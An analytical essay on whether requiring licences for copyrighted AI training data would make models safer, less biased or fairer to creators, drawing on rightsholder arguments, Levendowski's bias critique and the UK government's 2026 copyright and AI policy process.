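Groups that represent copyright owners argue that AI systems would be more trustworthy if developers had to license the works they train on. Technology companies and some legal scholars reply that this would make the systems worse. Both sides describe their own approach as the responsible one. Microsoft and GitHub told the US Copyright Office that developers could not feasibly get consent for enough data to build "responsible AI models" (quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement*, 2024).

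### The case for licensing

In *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, Kaufman (2025) argues that AI benefits from "responsibly sourced, high-quality copyrighted works". For example, a drug company that relies on AI for research decisions should train it on final published papers and leave out "junk" science, while a company that only wants to find experts in a field can accept a less careful selection. Users also need to know what the corpus contains. Kaufman also cites the research on model collapse and concludes that AI needs a clean supply of human work as more of the web becomes machine-written.

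Kaufman concedes that developers can sometimes lessen collapse by controlling the process closely and choosing the data carefully. This is a large concession, because commercial developers often do both already. Since keeping the original data also limits collapse, the research supports preserving old human text, and knowing which text is human, more than it supports licensing that text.

Kaufman is a managing director of the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), which arranges licences for copyright owners. In a presentation, CCC describes its starting point as "efficient, opt-in collective licenses", each of which covers works from many owners. CCC would gain business if more developers had to buy licences. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

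In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a US group that represents copyright owners. Kupferschmid writes that licensed professional content leads to "better, more trustworthy AI systems", while unlicensed scraping produces datasets that are "inconsistent, unverified, and legally risky".

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee takes up part of the argument in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), urging the government to make Britain a home for "responsible, licensing-based" AI. The committee's case is mainly economic, but it also wants British models whose training data outsiders can examine.

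The safety argument depends on the claims that payment keeps people producing new work, that licensed work is more accurate and less harmful than the alternatives, and that asking permission gives developers a reliable record of where their data came from.

### Payment and new human work

The economic reasoning starts from public goods, which are hard to keep people from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. An article on an open website is an example. The writer bears the cost of producing it, but anyone can copy it. The UK Government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that unpaid copying therefore weakens the incentive to create new works, but that overly tight restrictions would also do harm by limiting the spread of knowledge.

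The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* presents licensing as a reward that encourages creativity. Kupferschmid warns that if courts let developers train on works without paying, publishers and record companies will invest less in new authors and bands.

Payment can act as an incentive only for future work. A fee for a novel published in 2015 may help fund the next one, but how much new work results depends on the size of the fee and on how else AI affects creators' incomes.

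Suppose an illustrator earns £30,000 a year from commissions, and customers replace 40% of them with AI-generated pictures. The illustrator loses £12,000 a year. If developers pay £200 a year to train on the illustrator's pictures, the illustrator's total income is £18,200. An equally good image generator trained entirely on licensed work would take the same commissions, so licensing protects the supply of new pictures only if the fees come close to the losses.

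Individual creators have little reason to expect fees that large. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators' organisations, believes that few deals so far benefit individuals and that any payments will be very small, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's impact assessment found that most reported deals are between large rightsholders and large developers, and that it is often unclear whether freelancers receive anything.

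Some evidence suggests that creators are losing income. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee that more than 58% of photographers in one survey had lost work to generative AI. In a survey of authors, 86% said AI had reduced their earnings and 57% no longer considered writing a sustainable career. A study for an international confederation of creators' societies forecast that music and audiovisual creators would lose €22 billion in total by 2028. Groups that represent creators supplied or commissioned most of these figures, and people who have lost work may be more likely to answer such surveys. The figures also concern income, and people may keep creating for less money.

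Figures from the music service Deezer, which the committee also cites, illustrate the difference between income and output. In September 2025, fully AI-generated songs made up 28% of daily uploads, or 30,000 tracks, which implies about 77,000 other tracks. By January 2026 they made up 39%, or 60,000, which implies about 94,000 others. Daily uploads that Deezer did not count as fully AI-generated therefore rose by about a fifth, while fully AI-generated uploads doubled. Some of the remaining tracks may be AI music that Deezer's software missed, and four months is too short to establish a trend, but these figures show no sign of musicians releasing less.

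The effect of payment also differs between kinds of work. Scientific journals do not usually pay the researchers who write the papers, so licence fees would do little to encourage the research behind Kaufman's main example. The fees might pay for editing and corrections, which also affect accuracy.

Paid reporting is a stronger case. The House of Lords committee describes research by Ofcom, the British media regulator, on the "Google Zero" effect, in which Google answers a question directly and the reader never visits the publisher's site. The publisher loses advertising and subscriptions, even if the answer is accurate and names the source. This loss occurs when the system retrieves an article, whether or not a model trained on it. A fee for retrieval would address the loss more directly than a fee for training, and would help pay for the new facts a chatbot needs to answer questions about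 current events.

### Accuracy and harm

Kaufman's drug company would use "versions of record", the final published versions of research papers. That is sensible, but a developer can also get final versions from journals that let anyone reuse their papers. Final versions also contain errors, such as the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which several reputable journals have published.

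An opinion article in DC Journal asks whether readers would rather trust a model trained on professional authors and scientific journals or one trained on social media posts. The comparison treats licensed work and professional work as the same. However, copyright also covers informal writing, and the UK Government's list of companies with major licensing deals includes the discussion site Reddit, which has deals with OpenAI and Google. A corpus of social media posts can therefore be fully licensed.

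Professional writing can also teach a model prejudice. Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, describes word2vec, a Google program that represents each word as a list of numbers so that similar relationships between words appear as similar differences between the lists. If v stands for a word's list, researchers found that

v(programmer) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(homemaker)

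The program treated "homemaker" as the female counterpart of "computer programmer". Google had trained it on articles from Google News, for which the company had licensed material from several news agencies. The stereotype was present despite the licences and the work of the newspapers' editors.

Accurate work can also make a model more dangerous. A licensed archive of journals would put back some of the scientific writing that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. The few comparisons of models trained with and without protected works mostly measured knowledge and skill, so they are little evidence that licensed work is less harmful.

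Technology companies have a different objection. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the House of Lords committee that a single work's contribution to a large corpus is "in effect, zero". A book of 100,000 words contains roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one in 77 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus, so leaving out one book will rarely change a model's general ability. But leaving out all books could matter a great deal. A single book also matters more if it is the only source of a fact, as the study of pirated books suggested.

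The two sides come closest to agreement on specialist collections. Sinclair accepts that licensing may be appropriate for "distinctive datasets". Kaufman reports that developers want to license material that isn't online, since they gain no advantage from training on the same pages as their competitors. The UK Government also expects licensing to be more common for the small, specialised datasets that developers use in fine-tuning. A licence for a private archive of engineering reports, for example, could improve quality by giving the developer access to information that isn't on the web.

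### Permission and control over the data

According to CCC, licensing lets developers build and train AI responsibly so that people can trust its results. The UK Government notes that licences may require developers to name sources, report how they use the data or allow audits.

A continuing contract could improve safety in ways that a single crawl of the web cannot. For instance, a medical publisher could agree to tell the developer whenever it withdrew a paper, and the developer could agree to remove the paper from its training data before training the next model. But copyright law doesn't require such terms, and a developer without a licence could check public lists of withdrawn papers.

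A record of permission can also leave out the facts that matter most for safety. The UK Government explains that people who sign up to a social media platform give it a licence to use their posts, and the platform may then license those posts to AI developers. Both steps can be lawful even if nobody knows who wrote a post or whether it is true. Someone who posted material to poison training data would grant the platform the same licence as everyone else.

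The House of Lords committee notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors after copying books from pirate libraries. Obtaining data unlawfully can therefore be expensive, but a model learns the same things from a pirated copy as from a purchased one. Kupferschmid calls scraped datasets inconsistent, unverified and legally risky. Of these faults, only the legal risk necessarily comes from the lack of permission. A developer can correct the other two by cleaning and checking the data, and may still need to do so after buying a licence.

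### The argument that copyright makes AI more biased

Levendowski argues that copyright can make training data worse, because developers who fear lawsuits choose material that is easy to get and carries little legal risk, even if it gives a distorted picture of the world. Levendowski calls this material "biased, low-friction data".

The leading example is a collection of 1.6 million emails from Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed after a fraud. A US regulator put the emails online in 2003 during its investigation. The employees may still own the copyright, but hardly anyone expects them to sue. Researchers have therefore used the emails widely to train software such as spam filters, even though Enron's staff are a poor sample of the people who write emails.

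Old books carry even less legal risk. When Levendowski wrote, most works that were out of copyright in the United States dated from before 1923, when publishers printed far fewer books by women and by Black and gay writers. A model trained only on those books would learn "queer" as a word for strange or as an insult, but not as a word many people now use proudly to describe themselves. Wikipedia is more recent and has an open licence, but only 8.5% of its editors were women in a 2011 survey, and 16.1% in another study.

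Mantegna (2024), in *ARTificial*, extends the argument to licence fees. If the most suitable data costs money, developers may use worse data to save money, and the resulting models will probably be "more biased and less fair".

Whether this happens depends on the price and on who benefits. Suppose a medical archive would bring a developer £3 million in extra sales and spare patients harm worth £4 million. If the publisher charges £5 million, the purchase is worthwhile for society as a whole, but the developer would lose £2 million, so it uses free web pages instead. If developers could use the archive without paying, this one would, and the publisher would receive nothing.

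But the publisher has a reason to lower its price, because a sale at £2.5 million is better than no sale. Substitution is therefore more likely when bargaining is expensive, as it would be with the owners of millions of small websites. It is also more likely when most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer's customers, as it often does with safety. Requiring medical AI to meet a standard of accuracy would give the developer a reason to pay for better data, while a rule that requires only permission would leave it free to choose worse data, provided the data was lawful.

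Critics have questioned how much bias copyright causes. Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to Levendowski's argument, calls the benefits of freer access real but overstated, since recent textbooks may be no less biased than Wikipedia. Levendowski's own example of Google News supports this doubt.

Contrary to the argument, the largest developers trained on huge crawls of the web, including copyrighted pages, and defended the practice in court. Universities and small companies have probably felt more pressure to use low-risk data. That pressure could spread to all developers if courts or legislators required a licence for every work.

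Experiments partly support the concern about coverage. Models trained on the openly licensed Common Pile did worse at everyday common sense, and models trained without opted-out sites did worse at medical questions. But the researchers did not test these models for bias against groups of people, and Common Corpus shows that openly licensed text can cover many languages.

### Cost, competition and research

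The Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential* rejects the claim that getting permission is too burdensome. Writers for The Scholarly Kitchen point to collective licensing, which spares a developer from negotiating with every owner. An organisation signs up many authors or publishers, offers developers one set of terms and shares out the money. This works best where such organisations already exist, as they do for books and music. Most people who write about their hobbies on a personal website do not belong to such an organisation, yet their writing seems to be what the Common Pile lacked.

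The UK Government estimates that the worldwide market for AI training datasets was worth £2.2 billion, about 1% of the £197 billion investors put into AI in 2024. Data is therefore a small expense for the industry at present. The figure doesn't measure the cost of licensing all training data, because developers use much of it without paying.

Each side says that the other's policy favours large companies. Levendowski gives the example of a newcomer who wants to build a face detector that works better for Asian women. The newcomer has neither Facebook's supply of users' photographs nor the money for deals like IBM's $50 million cancer research partnership. Mantegna adds that only rich companies can afford to promise customers to cover the cost of any copyright claims. Kupferschmid replies that free use harms small companies too, because those that pay for licences, such as Bria.ai and Moonvalley,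 must compete with large companies that don't.

Both effects could occur. A fee is harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, but it is also harder for the small company to pay when its competitors don't. The link to safety is indirect. Easier entry could help someone build a less biased product, as in Levendowski's example, but it could also help careless developers enter the market.

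Researchers' access to data is more clearly connected to safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that licensing requirements could make valuable research too complicated or expensive, and sometimes impossible. The article *Fair Learning* argues that letting machine-learning systems train on copyrighted databases would encourage people to compile data and open it to public scrutiny, making AI "better, safer, and fairer". This is almost the reverse of the rightsholders' argument. Audits support the point about scrutiny, since outsiders could find the illegal images in LAION-5B only because its list of links was public. But audits do not show that commercial developers would publish their datasets if they could train on copyrighted work freely, and developers who already claim a right to train without permission often keep their datasets secret.

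An exception for research can meet some of these concerns without allowing free commercial training. British law already lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis if their research is non-commercial. Google and Microsoft told the House of Lords committee that this exception is too narrow, because universities often develop AI together with companies. A research centre at the University of Glasgow proposed extending it to all research and development before a product reaches the market, and requiring licensing and disclosure after that.

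The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, objected that developers would then train their models for free at the point where publishers have the most bargaining power. The committee rejected the extension. A narrower exception that covered only outside tests for bias or security faults would be less open to that objection.

### What the UK government decided

In December 2024 the British government consulted on four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring a licence in all cases, allowing AI training without permission, or allowing it unless the owner opted out. The government preferred the last option. According to the House of Lords committee, 88% of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that answered the online survey wanted licences in all cases, and 3% wanted the opt-out. Most responses came from the creative industries and many repeated template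 letters, so the result shows strong opposition among creators but doesn't measure what the public as a whole wants.

The committee published its report on 6 March 2026 and urged the government to rule out the opt-out system. On 18 March the UK Government said it no longer preferred that option, but it did not adopt another. It said it would not change the law until it was confident that reform would meet its aims. For now, it will not intervene in the licensing market and will work with industry on voluntary guidance about disclosing training data.

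The government said it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects the development and use of AI in Britain. Much of this uncertainty is about investment. An analysis cited by Meta put British AI investment in 2025 at $6.4 billion if the law allowed commercial AI training without a licence, and $1.9 billion to $3.2 billion if it did not. The House of Lords committee objected that the analysis ignored possible losses to the creative industries. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre told members there was little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies went elsewhere.

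The UK Government says that any reform must give developers access to "high quality content". Its impact assessment goes further, stating that the creative industries produce the high-quality content "needed to train the best AI models", but the executive summary cites no evidence for this. The assessment also recognises that generated data could change the role of copyrighted works in training, and it neither puts a monetary value on the options nor chooses one. The consultation's three objectives were more openness about training data, more control and payment for rightsholders, and better access to data for developers, none of which concerns how a finished model behaves.

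British law would also have limited reach. Large developers told the UK Government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, so a rule about training in Britain would not change those models. The strictest option would require developers to follow British copyright rules for any model offered in Britain, even one trained abroad. The impact assessment warns that some developers might delay releasing their models there or withdraw them.

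### Fairness to creators

Kaufman also appeals to justice, arguing that people who put labour into a work should decide how others use it. This argument doesn't depend on test results. If researchers found that licensed and unlicensed books produced identical models, a novelist whose book a developer took from a pirate library would still have the same complaint.

Demands for payment for past use are based almost entirely on fairness, on the view that developers owe creators the money. In a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, cited by the House of Lords committee, 92% of members who responded wanted compensation for any earlier use of their work in AI training. Such payments could help authors keep writing, but they would not change what existing models have learned.

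Safety and fairness can also favour different policies. The UK Government describes an Indian proposal, published in December 2025, that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to but require them to pay into a common fund for rightsholders. This fits the safety argument well because it would pay creators without narrowing the training data, but it would also remove the owners' right to refuse. Kaufman argues that training generally requires the author's voluntary consent, so on that view the policy would be a serious wrong even if it made models safer.

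A developer may also make a model safer by leaving out creators' work, such as papers on dangerous viruses. Under a licensing system, the publishers of those papers would then earn nothing. Mantegna points out that copyright also does nothing for the low-paid workers who label data and filter out harmful material. Their work affects a model's behaviour more directly than most novels do, so a payment scheme designed for safety would have to include these workers.
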